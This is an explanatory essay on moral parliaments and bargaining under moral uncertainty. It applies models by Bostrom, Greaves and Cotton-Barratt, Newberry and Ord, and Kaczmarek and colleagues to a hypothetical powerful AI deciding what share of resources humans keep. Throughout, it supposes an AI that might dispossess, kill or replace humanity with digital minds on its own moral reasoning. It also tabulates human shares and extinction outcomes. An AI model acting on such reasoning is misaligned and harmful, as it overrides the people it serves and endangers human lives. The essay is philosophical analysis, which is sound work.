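# How a moral parliament would treat humanity: disagreement points, representation shares and trades

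## What a moral parliament is and what it would decide about humanity

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when one does not know which moral theory is correct. The decider imagines an assembly in which every moral theory has representatives, with more for theories that seem more probable, and then does whatever that assembly would agree on. Philosophers usually discuss it as a way for people to resolve everyday dilemmas, such as whether to eat meat or how to divide a donation between charities, but the procedure does not require a human decider.

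A harder case is a very powerful AI that wants to do what is right but, after much thought, is still unsure which moral theory is true. It controls energy, land and raw materials that humans also need. On some of the theories it takes seriously, killing or dispossessing existing people would be a grave wrong, while on others the best use of everything within reach may be something other than keeping humans alive. What would humans get if the AI put the matter to a moral parliament?

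The conflict has a plausible basis. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that conscious machine minds could one day turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do, because they would take few resources to copy, could think thousands of times faster and would need neither houses nor clean air. In their hypothetical example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which gives 120 months of life instead of one. Anyone who cares impartially about welfare has to take that comparison seriously. Morality itself would then put pressure on humans, even if the machine were neither selfish nor malicious.

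The case assumes that moral reasons motivate the AI, and that it hedges between the theories it finds plausible instead of acting on just one. Both assumptions can be disputed. Shulman and Bostrom say only that a mind with perfect moral motivation could exist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes philosophers, including Weatherson, Harman and Hedden, who think uncertainty about basic moral principles has no bearing on what anyone ought to do.

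### The basic terms

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory is correct, even when one knows all the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could buy either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know exactly what the money would do and still not know whether she is obliged to give it away. The AI is in the same position on a larger scale, since it could foresee the consequences of every policy open to it and still not know which one it ought to choose.

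A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a theory being true. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves imagines someone with a 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and a 10% credence that it is seriously wrong.

A delegate is an imagined representative of one moral theory, who wants only what that theory ranks highest. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a dinner order. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of pigs and other vertebrates matters too, 10% that clams count as well, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. In a parliament of a hundred delegates, forty favour the pork pie, which Kira would enjoy most, and the other sixty strongly oppose it. The linguine is acceptable to fifty delegates,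 but the ten who represent all animals strongly object to it. No delegate strongly objects to the curry, though few rank it first. Newberry and Ord think the curry would most plausibly win. They offer this as a reasonable guess, since the example does not specify how much each side minds losing, but it illustrates that the largest bloc does not automatically get its way and that an option few delegates rank first can win.

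The disagreement point, also called the threat point, is the outcome assumed to follow if the delegates reach no agreement. If two flatmates can't agree on a shared meal and each cooks alone, the two separate meals are their disagreement point. It also affects what they agree to when they do share a meal, because the flatmate who cooks well alone has less to lose and can hold out for more.

A Pareto improvement is a change that some delegates prefer and none opposes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a utilitarianism that counts only humans and one that counts every sentient creature. One applicant wants to inject rats with huge numbers of random chemicals in search of a migraine drug, and another wants to hand out leaflets promoting veganism. Both projects score zero on the humans-only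 theory, but on the all-species theory the rat experiments score −50 and the leaflets +20. Moving the money from the experiments to the leaflets is therefore a Pareto improvement, and a parliament that failed to do so would waste a gain that no delegate opposes.

### Bostrom's proposal and what it left open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the idea on 1 January 2009 in a blog post that reported joint work with Toby Ord; Newberry and Ord date the idea to 2006. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009) starts from the difficulty of comparing value across moral theories. Suppose you are unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness, and an action would raise the total by 5 units and lower the average by 2. (Creating a person who is happy, but less happy than everyone else, could do this.) You cannot simply weight each change by your credence in the theory and add the results, because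 nobody has established what a unit of the average is worth in units of the total. The main rival to the parliament, a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness, requires this comparison.

Bostrom suggested avoiding the question with a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain with one another for support on various issues, and then they vote. They believe that each option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the vote, but the option with the most votes always wins. This false belief gives a majority bloc a reason to compromise. A bloc with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else if it knew the real rule, but it thinks it has a 49% chance of losing.

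For example, he gave 10% credence to total utilitarianism and 90% to moral egoism, the theory that one should pursue one's own interests. A person with these credences lives mostly selfishly but donates some income to research on existential risks, because this matters enormously to the utilitarian delegates and the egoists give up little. Delegates for a theory with little credence can thus win on the few issues they care about most by conceding the rest. This might appeal to someone worried about humanity's place in the AI's plans, whichever side turns out to be the minority.

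Bostrom rightly called the model a metaphor and "a bit under-determined". In a follow-up comment, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he conceded that he had no rule for setting the agenda and no full account of the blackmail he wanted to forbid among delegates. Three of the model's gaps are serious if we want to predict what humans would receive.

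Giving theories seats in proportion to their credence does not guarantee them proportional power. Under simple majority rule, a theory with 51% of the seats decides everything, even if another holds 49%. A theory's representation share is what it receives on account of its credence. This could be seats, a weight in a bargaining formula (as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt), a stock of resources to spend, or a chance of deciding alone.

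A moral parliament can also deadlock. When a real legislature passes nothing, the existing law usually stays in force, but an imaginary one has no existing law to fall back on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, because theories do not literally bargain. Anyone using the model therefore has to choose a disagreement point, the outcome if there is no deal, and defend that choice. In the AI's case, it could be that the AI leaves people alone, or that a single theory drawn by lot decides what happens to everything. The negotiation over humanity's survival would start from a very different place in each case.

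The outcome also depends on which issues the delegates consider together. A commenter on the LessWrong post supposes a single decision between A and B. One theory holds that A is vastly worse, while a slightly more probable theory holds that A is a tiny bit better. If this is the only issue, the delegates of the less probable theory have nothing to offer, and A wins. If there is also a second issue, on which the majority has more at stake, the two sides can trade votes across the issues, which is called bundled bargaining. Newberry and Ord note that a parliament could decide one dinner, all dinners or every choice in a lifetime, and that wider agendas leave more room for compromise but make it much harder to work out what the compromise would be. They recommend using common sense to choose the scale, which is reasonable advice for Kira but less helpful when the scale might determine whether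 a species survives.

### What the delegates would want for human beings

The total view holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, whoever enjoys it. Its delegate has no hostility or special attachment to humans and would send resources wherever they produce the most welfare. Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds exist and would get more welfare from those resources, simple utilitarian reasoning supports transferring everything to them and letting humanity perish once it is no longer useful. This assumes that a suitably built AI could be conscious. If no machine can have welfare, the delegate loses the reason to prefer machines to people.

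The view also has no separate rule against killing. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) defines traditional utilitarianism as the theory that an act is right if and only if no available alternative yields a greater sum of positive minus negative well-being. He then describes a case in which someone can painlessly kill all humans and replace them with other beings, perhaps sentient machines, raising the total, possibly only slightly. Under this definition, doing so is right. Utilitarians have often answered smaller cases of this kind by saying that killing is unlikely to be the best act in real life. That answer is decent when the agent is a fallible human, but much weaker when the agent is an AI that can carry out the replacement reliably. Still, the delegate need not insist on violence. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hopes that humans will one day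 step down in favour of wiser and happier successors and may well have a slow, peaceful handover in mind.

Person-affecting views tie morality to how particular people fare. Shulman and Bostrom cite Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict reading, there is no duty to create new minds, however blissful, and there is a duty not to create them if they would harm people who already exist. This protects living humans but not humanity as a continuing species, because people not yet born have no claim to be brought into existence. It also stops favouring humans over digital minds once the digital minds exist, since they are then existing individuals with interests of their own. This delegate's advice to an AI would therefore depend on whether the AI consulted it before or after creating them. Milder versions only give existing people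 extra weight. "Asymmetric" versions, which see strong reasons against creating miserable lives but none for creating happy ones, may accept large losses for existing humans to prevent such misery.

Rights-based (deontological) views forbid certain acts, such as killing innocent people, whatever good would come of them. Many also forbid taking someone's property to give it to others who would benefit more, and treat giving away one's own property as admirable but optional. Delegates for these views would therefore defend human lives and property. They might offer humans little support in claiming resources that no one yet owns, which could include most of what a very powerful AI would eventually use. Some other non-utilitarian principles do not favour humans. For example, Shulman and Bostrom consider an equal basic income paid to both humans and fast-multiplying digital minds. As the population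 grows, the stipend falls towards what a digital mind needs to keep running, which is less than a human needs to stay alive.

A human-protecting view is any theory on which the survival or rights of existing humans matter greatly and more resources soon add little value. Many rights-based theories and some person-affecting theories meet this definition, but a person-affecting theory does not if it holds that every existing person could keep benefiting from more wealth without limit.

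Under the strong form of negative utilitarianism that Knutsson discusses, the only aim is to minimise suffering. An empty world contains none, so if someone could kill all sentient beings painlessly, doing so appears to be right, even in a near-paradise where the only remaining pain is mild and brief. Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection in 1955 against a related theory of his own, and R. N. Smart presented it in English in 1958. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism fares no better, and his comparison shows how the two delegates in the parliament differ. Suppose that the AI could replace humanity with a far larger population that had more joy and more suffering, and whose joy outweighed its suffering. The total-view delegate would vote for the replacement and the negative utilitarian against it. Both might accept a world without humans, but the total-view delegate would want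 it full of other sentient beings, while the negative utilitarian would want it empty. Weaker forms of negative utilitarianism, which count happiness but give suffering more weight, fall somewhere between these positions.

### Resources and protections

Some of what these delegates would argue about is divisible, such as energy, matter, land and computing power. An AI that is unsure how to use these resources can give part to one purpose and part to another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the everyday example of James, who can split a charitable budget between poverty relief and animal welfare in any proportion. Even delegates who disagree completely about the best use of a budget can each get some of what they want.

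Protection from being killed mostly can't be granted in part, because each person either survives or doesn't. An AI that spared nine people in ten would still have broken a ban on killing many times over. The same is true, to a slightly lesser degree, of protection against dispossession. A tax can take a small part of someone's property, but a delegate who regards any taking as a violation of rights would find even that unacceptable.

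The two categories overlap at subsistence. People die without a certain amount of food and energy, so the first portion of resources that humans receive is a protection, and only the resources above it can vary without causing deaths. An AI could keep a promise never to attack anyone and still starve everyone by outbidding them for the food and energy they need.

Although the choice between killing and sparing humanity is indivisible, the delegates could still agree on a lottery that gives humanity some probability of being spared. Bargaining models routinely allow this, but some delegates may be unable to make sense of such an offer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that each theory ranks gambles as expected utility theory prescribes, by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, and they admit that not all moral theories do. A theory that prohibits killing the innocent may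 have no settled view on how bad it is to run a one-in-ten risk of doing so.

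## How credence becomes bargaining power

Suppose the AI has 10% credence in a human-protecting view and 90% credence in the total view. The human-protecting view's representation share could be a weight in a bargaining formula, a tenth of the seats, a tenth of the resources, or a one-in-ten chance of deciding alone. These options can leave humans with very different amounts of resources.

### Credence as a weight in a formula

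Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 for people who could all gain from a deal but disagree about which deal to make. The AI scores every option from the standpoint of each theory, then subtracts the score that theory gives to the disagreement point. What remains is the theory's gain from the deal. The AI raises each gain to the power of its credence in the theory, multiplies the results, and picks the option with the largest product. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, scores u₁ and u₂, and disagreement scores d₁ and d₂, it maximises

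(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

The options include lotteries and exclude anything that would leave a delegate worse off than disagreement. Multiplying the gains favours compromise, because a gain of zero for one theory makes the product zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which three options have values of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories, with disagreement at (0, 0). The middle option wins whenever the credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%.

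Nash derived the unweighted version of the rule, in which all the exponents are equal, from four axioms. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list them:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one bargainer's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the outcome.
- Pareto optimality: no Pareto improvement on the outcome is available.
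- Symmetry: bargainers with the same scores and the same disagreement score end up equally well off.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that would not have won changes nothing.

Scale invariance is especially useful for moral uncertainty because it avoids Bostrom's problem of comparing units of value across theories. If the total view's delegate multiplied all its numbers by a million, every product would grow by the same factor, and the same option would still have the highest product.

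Greaves and Cotton-Barratt deliberately drop symmetry, since a theory with 90% credence should count for more than a theory with 10%. They also cite an objection to the last axiom from Luce and Raiffa (1957), who argue that the best outcome a bargainer could have hoped for may reasonably affect what it settles for, even if that outcome was never going to be chosen.

Another advantage of the weighted rule over following the theory with the most credence is that splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the result. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in egoism. Each variant has only 9%, so egoism has the most credence. Under the weighted rule, the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent, so humans would neither gain nor lose from how finely the AI classified its moral theories. If the AI divided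 its 10% credence in a human-protecting view between two copies, at 4% and 6%, the factors would be x^0.04 and x^0.06, and their product would still be x^0.10.

### What the formula gives humans

In a simple model of the bargain, let h be the fraction of all resources that humans receive. The total view scores the outcome at 1 − h, assuming that digital minds would turn every unit into far more welfare than humans could. The AI's credence in the human-protecting view is p, and its credence in the total view is 1 − p. The disagreement point is (0, 0), meaning that each delegate expects its own worst outcome if the talks fail. Those outcomes could not both happen, because humans would have to receive both nothing and everything. The point is a benchmark, and other disagreement points would change the results.

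Suppose first that the human-protecting view values resources linearly, so its score is simply h. The AI then maximises h^p × (1 − h)^(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum p ln h + (1 − p) ln(1 − h), which peaks where

p/h = (1 − p)/(1 − h)

The solution is h = p. With 10% credence in the human-protecting view, humans get 10% of everything.

A linear score does not suit a human-protecting view, however, because it never levels off. A better score is h/(h + k), where k is the share at which the view is half satisfied. Let k be one millionth. A share of one millionth then scores 0.5, a share of 99 millionths scores 0.99, and no share can score more than 1. The product now peaks where

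pk(1 − h) = (1 − p)h(h + k)

When h is small but much larger than k, the left side is close to pk and the right side is close to (1 − p)h². This gives h ≈ √(pk/(1 − p)). Solving the equation exactly gives the same shares at the precision shown here:

| Credence in the human-protecting view | Human share, linear score | Human share, score h/(h + k) | Score of the human-protecting view in the second case |
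|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.990 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.033% | 0.997 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.999 |

At 10% credence, humans get 1/300 of what they would get in the linear case, yet the human-protecting view is almost fully satisfied. Once humans have a few hundred times k, further resources can raise that view's score by less than half a percentage point, while each additional unit still lowers the total view's score by as much as the first. The human share is also surprisingly insensitive to credence, rising only tenfold as credence increases from 1% to 50%.

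These shares may be larger than they look. The Earth intercepts roughly one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so if the resources were the Sun's entire output, 0.01% would be around 200,000 times the sunlight that now reaches Earth. If the resources were only those of the Earth, 0.01% could mean mass starvation, and one millionth would be an absurd value for k. With k at one thousandth and 10% credence, humans would get 1% and the view would score only 0.91. The smooth curve is also unrealistic near subsistence, where half of what a person needs to survive is worth much less than half the value of the full amount.

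The curve also affects whether the AI might gamble with humanity. When both scores are linear, the formula ranks giving humans 10% for certain and giving them a 10% chance of everything equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this dubious, because people who want to split a charitable budget between two causes would not generally be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum. The curved score favors the guarantee, because a certain 0.033% scores 0.997 for the human-protecting view and a 10% chance of everything scores only 0.1.

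The small share does not depend on the disputed fourth axiom either. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the best-known alternative to Nash's, replaces that axiom and gives each bargainer the same fraction of the most it could have gained. For two equally probable theories in this model, it also gives humans about 0.1%.

### Credence as seats

Newberry and Ord tentatively recommend proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before the ballot, delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, put forward new options, or agree to back a compromise. A lottery then picks the winner, and each option's chance equals its share of the votes. If ninety delegates vote for one plan and ten for another, the second has a one-in-ten chance. This lottery actually takes place, whereas Bostrom's delegates only believed that one would.

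The number of seats does not settle what the delegates would agree on. Both sides in the AI's parliament might prefer a small guaranteed reserve for humans to a lottery over everything, but reserves of many different sizes could satisfy both. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that Newberry and Ord don't specify a formal bargaining model that would pick one. Predicting what humans would receive therefore requires adding something like Nash's formula to proportional chances voting.

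### Credence as property

In the Moral Marketplace Theory of Kaczmarek and colleagues, each theory's representative owns a share of the decider's resources equal to the credence in that theory. Representatives may spend their shares as they like and sign contracts only when both sides benefit. In one example, Jane wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours soup kitchens in her home town. Neither representative has anything to offer the other, so each funds its own cause, and Jane's money is divided in proportion to her credences.

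In other cases the representatives would waste their money if they acted separately. Suppose Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favours a contraception charity. If each representative spends half the money on its favourite, the effects cancel out. Both agree that malaria nets do some good. With f, c and m as the fractions of the money given to fertility, contraception and malaria, Kaczmarek and colleagues score the outcome at 10f − 10c + 3m for total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m for anti-natalism. Both score zero if they act separately. Under Nash's formula, all the money then goes to malaria nets, and both score three.

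The marketplace uses the unweighted formula because credence already determines how much money each representative owns. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard the difference from the weighted version as unimportant for their purposes, but without the weights the outcome can depend on how one counts theories. Suppose Jane splits her total utilitarianism into two nearly identical versions with 25% credence each. Their representatives still own half of the money between them, so the disagreement point doesn't change. But the product now includes the utilitarian gain twice, and it is largest when about 1% of the money goes to the fertility charity instead of malaria nets. Adding the credence exponents would prevent this, but it would count credence twice, once in the property and again in the formula.

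Ownership also lets an undemanding theory leave the agent free to choose how to use its share. George has saved for a new car and is fairly confident in a common-sense morality on which giving the money to charity is admirable but optional. He also has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give it away. Singer's representative will donate its share. The common-sense representative is indifferent, so Kaczmarek and colleagues let George either donate the rest or buy the car. An AI might have a similar choice. If a rights-based representative owned part of the resources and had no view about how to use things nobody had previously owned, the AI could use that part for humans or for digital minds without wronging anyone according to that theory.

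### Credence as lottery tickets

Property rights don't help when a choice can't be divided. For these cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose giving each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in its theory. The winner decides, but before the draw the representatives can make contracts about what each would do if it won.

They illustrate this with a flooded quarry, where ten giraffes are trapped in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. The decider can save all the animals in one shaft and none in the other, or leave both shafts open and save some of each. She has equal credence in a theory that counts all these animals equally and a theory that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A fair draw between the two theories' favourite options has an expected score of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both shafts open scores 16 and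 8, so both theories' representatives agree to leave them open whoever wins the draw.

Sometimes no such contract is possible. For example, the decider may be able to stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers only by pushing a man into its path. If she has 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in a theory that forbids it, the lottery then gives her a 10% chance of killing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether this is acceptable. One finds it plausible, another finds it "wildly unattractive", and they say Newberry and Ord are among those likely to object.

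They therefore offer a second version, in which the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real but the decider takes the option most likely to win it. The man by the track is then safe, but the change is dangerous for any group whose protection depends on a minority theory. If the only question were whether to spare humanity, and the human-protecting view had 10% credence and nothing to trade, humans would have a one-in-ten chance of survival under the lottery and none under the second version.

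### Does the proportional share need an argument?

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) presents an earlier version of the marketplace idea, which divides a person's money and time between imagined sub-agents in proportion to credence. Someone with 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in a person-affecting view might put 60% of her donations into preventing human extinction and 40% into reducing poverty. Plant thinks many people would find this split reasonable. He also likes that someone with 10% credence in Singer's demanding view would give away only around 10% of her resources.

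One objection is that this assumes a proportional split, which a theory of moral uncertainty ought to derive. Being 10% confident in a claim is not ordinarily a reason to give it a tenth of anything. The weighted formula at least derives a proportional split, though only when the theories value resources linearly. A defender of the marketplace can correctly answer that "80% confident, so 80% of the resources" is easier to make sense of than "80% confident, so 80% of the bargaining power", but this doesn't explain why either should follow.

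A partial argument for proportionality applies to both. If splitting a theory into copies should make no difference, then the weight for 10% credence must equal the sum of the weights for 4% and 6%, and likewise for every other division. Provided that more credence never means less weight, only weights proportional to credence satisfy this. This is a good reason to prefer proportional weights to, say, squared ones, but it doesn't settle whether property, seats or an exponent should be proportional to credence, which is the choice that matters most for humans.

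Intuition gives some support to the property rights approach, but it may not be reliable. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd considers whether the urge to split donations is just a bias. Investors often spread their savings evenly over the funds they are offered, so someone offered four bond funds and one stock fund will often put four-fifths into bonds, while a similar person offered the reverse will often put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty holds up much better on reflection than the matching intuition about investments. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that some large philanthropists appear to split billions of dollars along these lines. Neither point is strong evidence that splitting is correct, but together they suggest that it is more than a bias.

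Lloyd also shows that treating credence as property can give a different split from treating it as an exponent. He imagines a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in a theory that favours future generations. Suppose the first theory is risk-averse and values a fraction h of the money at √h, while the second values its own fraction linearly. A marketplace would still give global health 60% of the money. With disagreement at (0, 0), the weighted formula gives it three-sevenths, or about 43%, because each extra dollar adds less to the first theory's score as its share grows.

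The same effect shrinks humanity's share from 10% to 0.033% in the model above. Whether this is unfair depends on why the human-protecting view's score flattens. If humans already have almost everything they need, a larger share would do little for them, and the view's delegate has little reason to complain. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive each theory's scores from its ranking of gambles. A theory that places a high value on vast resources for humans but is extremely averse to risking their survival could therefore have exactly the same scores as one that places little value on extra resources. The risk-averse theory's delegate would accept 0.033% out of caution, and property would protect that theory better.

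### When credence depends on the option

All four methods assume that the AI has a single credence in each theory. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should vary with the situation and even with the action under consideration. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need if a military blockade continues. Because the robot cannot predict the blockade well, they would reduce the weight of utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

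They prove that, with credences like these, a broad class of methods for combining theories can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires an option to rank higher overall if every theory prefers it. Suppose one theory scores option A at 10 and option B at 9, while another scores them at 2 and 1, so both prefer A. If the first theory has 10% credence when the AI evaluates A but 90% when it evaluates B, the weighted averages are 2.8 for A and 8.2 for B, so B ranks higher even though both theories prefer A. The weighted Nash formula would also rank B higher if its exponents varied in this way.

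Szabo and Modgil see this as related to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't think it is necessarily a flaw, but it would be an odd way to run a parliament, because a delegate's voting power would depend on which motion was being counted. The robot's problem also seems mainly about facts. A sensible utilitarian would already discount an unreliable forecast about the blockade without becoming less confident in utilitarianism. An AI that kept factual and moral uncertainty separate could fix the delegates' weights before the debate, and an option that every delegate preferred would then win.

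### Comparison with maximising expected choiceworthiness

The main rival method adds up the theories' scores, weighted by credence, instead of multiplying gains. Its supporters argue that it treats moral uncertainty just as expected utility theory treats uncertainty about facts. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the analogy is weak, partly because a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, while moral theories may share no common scale.

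For humans, almost everything depends on that scale. Suppose the human-protecting view has the same curved score as before, and let s be the number of times more the total view has at stake. The AI then maximises

p × h/(h + k) + (1 − p) × s × (1 − h)

When s is 1 and p is 10%, the best human share is again about 0.033%, so the two methods nearly agree. At the same credence, the best share is zero if the total view has more than about 111,000 times as much at stake as the human-protecting view. At 1% credence, the cut-off is about 10,000 times. Stakes this large would not be surprising on a total view that counts immense populations of digital minds. If the total view instead had 10,000 times less at stake than the human-protecting view, humans would get about 3.3% at 10% credence.

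Nash's formula does not depend on s. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it somewhat more resistant than its rival to fanaticism, the tendency of a very improbable theory to determine decisions because it assigns them enormous stakes. It is not immune, because an unfavourable disagreement point can still leave a highly probable theory in a weak bargaining position. They also say it is unclear whether fanaticism is always a mistake. A person who is almost certain of consequentialism might be right to refuse to kill for a slightly greater good solely because of a lingering doubt.

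Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2019 draft tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, because the formula ranks splitting a budget and gambling with it equally, and because its recommendation can change when someone treats two decisions as one. The version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024 is more favourable to bargaining. In the abstract, they call it an open question which approach is better, and Kaczmarek and colleagues quote their conclusion that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor "clearly inferior". The working-paper page at the Global Priorities Institute still gives the older conclusion. Both objections remain in the published article, and Kaczmarek and colleagues try to answer them, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt no longer conclude that they make bargaining inferior.

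## What humans receive under each disagreement point

At 10% credence in the human-protecting view, the weighted formula gave humans 0.033% of all resources, partly because of the assumption that each delegate expects its own worst outcome if the talks break down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat that outcome as one of several candidates for the disagreement point, and replacing it can raise the human share to 10% or cut it to zero.

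The rest of the model stays the same. Under the human-protecting view, a human share h has a value of h/(h + k), where k is one millionth. Under the total view, which has 90% credence, it has a value of 1 − h. Each delegate can refuse any deal it ranks below deadlock.

| What happens if the talks fail | Total view's score at deadlock | Human-protecting view's score at deadlock | Human share after bargaining | Human-protecting view's score after bargaining |
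|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, with all resources wasted | 0 | 0 | 0.033% | 0.997 |
| Extinction, with digital minds using everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Status quo: humans keep what they have and the rest of the universe lies idle | 0 | 0.9 | 0.11% | 0.999 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.011% | 0.991 |
| Proportional ownership | 0.9 | 0.99999 | 10% | 0.99999 |

### Who loses more from deadlock

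Like the flatmate who cooks well alone, a delegate with little to lose from deadlock can hold out for better terms. This explains every row of the table. Let t be the total view's score at deadlock and v the human-protecting view's. The gains from a deal are then 1 − h − t and h/(h + k) − v, and the weighted product of these gains peaks where

pk / [(h + k)² × (h/(h + k) − v)] = (1 − p)/(1 − h − t)

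If h is much larger than k, but small compared with what the total view could gain, this simplifies to

h ≈ √[pk/(1 − p) × (1 − t)/(1 − v)]

The total view could gain at most 1 − t from a deal, and the human-protecting view at most 1 − v. Humans therefore get more the worse deadlock would be for the total view, and less the worse it would be for the human-protecting view. When t and v are both zero, the last fraction equals 1 and the formula gives 0.033%, as before.

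In the status quo row, humans hold nine millionths of everything, which gives their delegate a score of 0.9. That delegate can gain only 0.1 more, while the total view's delegate can still gain from a universe of idle matter. The fraction rises to 10, and the human share rises by a factor of the square root of 10, to about 0.11%, more than a hundred times what humans hold at the start.

Random dictatorship reverses the positions. Digital minds have a 90% chance of getting everything and humans have a 10% chance, so the total view scores 0.9 and the human-protecting view scores 0.1. The total view's delegate is nearly content with this lottery, but the human delegate will probably lose everything. The fraction falls to one ninth, and the human share falls to about 0.011%.

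Under proportional ownership, the human delegate starts with a tenth of the resources and keeps it. The total view's delegate would like some of that share but can offer only other resources in return, so they have nothing to trade. The total view's score at deadlock is 0.9, the same as under random dictatorship. Humans get 900 times as much as they do under random dictatorship because a guaranteed tenth of the resources almost fully satisfies their delegate, who values it well above a one-in-ten chance of getting everything.

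If the human-protecting view valued resources linearly, the choice of disagreement point would hardly matter, because humans would get about 10% in every row except the one where digital minds use everything. Lloyd makes a similar point about charity, where random dictatorship and the worst-case point both split a budget in proportion to credence if both theories are linear. The rows differ because extra resources add less value on the human-protecting view once human needs are largely met.

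In Lloyd's example, a donor has 60% credence in a global health theory that values a fraction h of the money at √h. Random dictatorship gives this theory a 60% chance of the whole sum, which it values at 0.6, the same as a guaranteed 36%. Its delegate will therefore accept anything above 36%, and the weighted formula gives the theory about half the money, compared with 43% under the worst-case point. Random dictatorship thus helps the cautious theory when it has most of the credence, but hurts it in the AI's case, where it has little.

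The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem as Nash's, because it measures each delegate's gain from the same disagreement point. In its standard unweighted form, it would give humans about 0.1% if deadlock means waste, nothing if it means digital minds use everything, 0.32% if it means the status quo, 0.033% if it means random dictatorship and 10% if it means ownership. The disagreement points rank in the same order as in the table. The choice of disagreement point arguably matters even more here, since credence can influence the unweighted solution only through that point. If it is the status quo, a human-protecting view with 1% credence would get as much as one with 99%.

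### Two meanings of extinction

If the disagreement point is that humanity dies out, it must also specify what happens to the resources that remain. If nobody uses them, the total view's delegate loses as much as the human delegate, so both have a strong reason to make a deal. If digital minds use them as well as possible, the total view's delegate already has everything it wants, and it refuses any deal that gives humans anything because that would leave it worse off.

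Between these two cases, humans do well only if the total view's loss from deadlock is many times what humans need. Suppose digital minds take over after the talks fail, but the delay and confusion destroy 1% of the value they could have created. The total view then scores 0.99 at deadlock. Humans get about 0.0033%, which is still 33 times k, and their delegate scores 0.97. If deadlock destroys only one ten-thousandth of the value, humans get about 2.8 times k and a score of 0.74. If it destroys one millionth, they get less than a tenth of k and a score of 0.08. Near the subsistence threshold, that could mean most of them die.

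There is a natural argument for letting the total view decide what the AI does if bargaining fails. If the theories can't compromise, the AI might as well do whatever is most likely to be right, and it has 90% credence in the total view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss always following one's favourite theory as a rival to bargaining, and here the same rule is the fallback.

The favourite-theory rule makes a poor fallback because the leading theory's delegate never has to bargain. Suppose the AI's credence in the human-protecting view rose from 49% to 51%. Deadlock would now give humans everything, and because that view's score keeps rising, if only slightly, as humans get more, its delegate would refuse to give up any of their share. The human share would jump from nothing to 100%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt criticise the favourite-theory rule for ignoring how much is at stake under each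 theory, and a parliament with this fallback would have the same fault.

### When a delegate prefers extinction

Suppose strong negative utilitarianism also gets a delegate, with 1% credence taken from the total view. The total view then has 89%, and the human-protecting view still has 10%. If deadlock means extinction with all resources wasted, it is the best possible outcome for this delegate, because it leaves the universe empty.

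The delegate refuses every deal that leaves the universe inhabited, because it considers them all worse than the disagreement point. The AI would therefore leave the universe empty, although that outcome is terrible according to theories that hold 99% of its credence. Lowering the credence in the delegate's theory wouldn't change this, because the exponents in the formula rank only the deals that survive the veto. A delegate whose theory had a credence of one in a billion would block the same deals as one whose theory had a credence of one in two.

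The same mechanism gives humans nothing if digital minds use everything at deadlock, but it protects humans if deadlock preserves the status quo. If humans already hold nine millionths of everything, their delegate can refuse any deal that leaves them with less, however improbable the delegate's theory is. So someone who relies on the status quo to guarantee human survival can't object to vetoes in general. They need a reason to think that what humans now hold deserves this protection and an empty universe doesn't.

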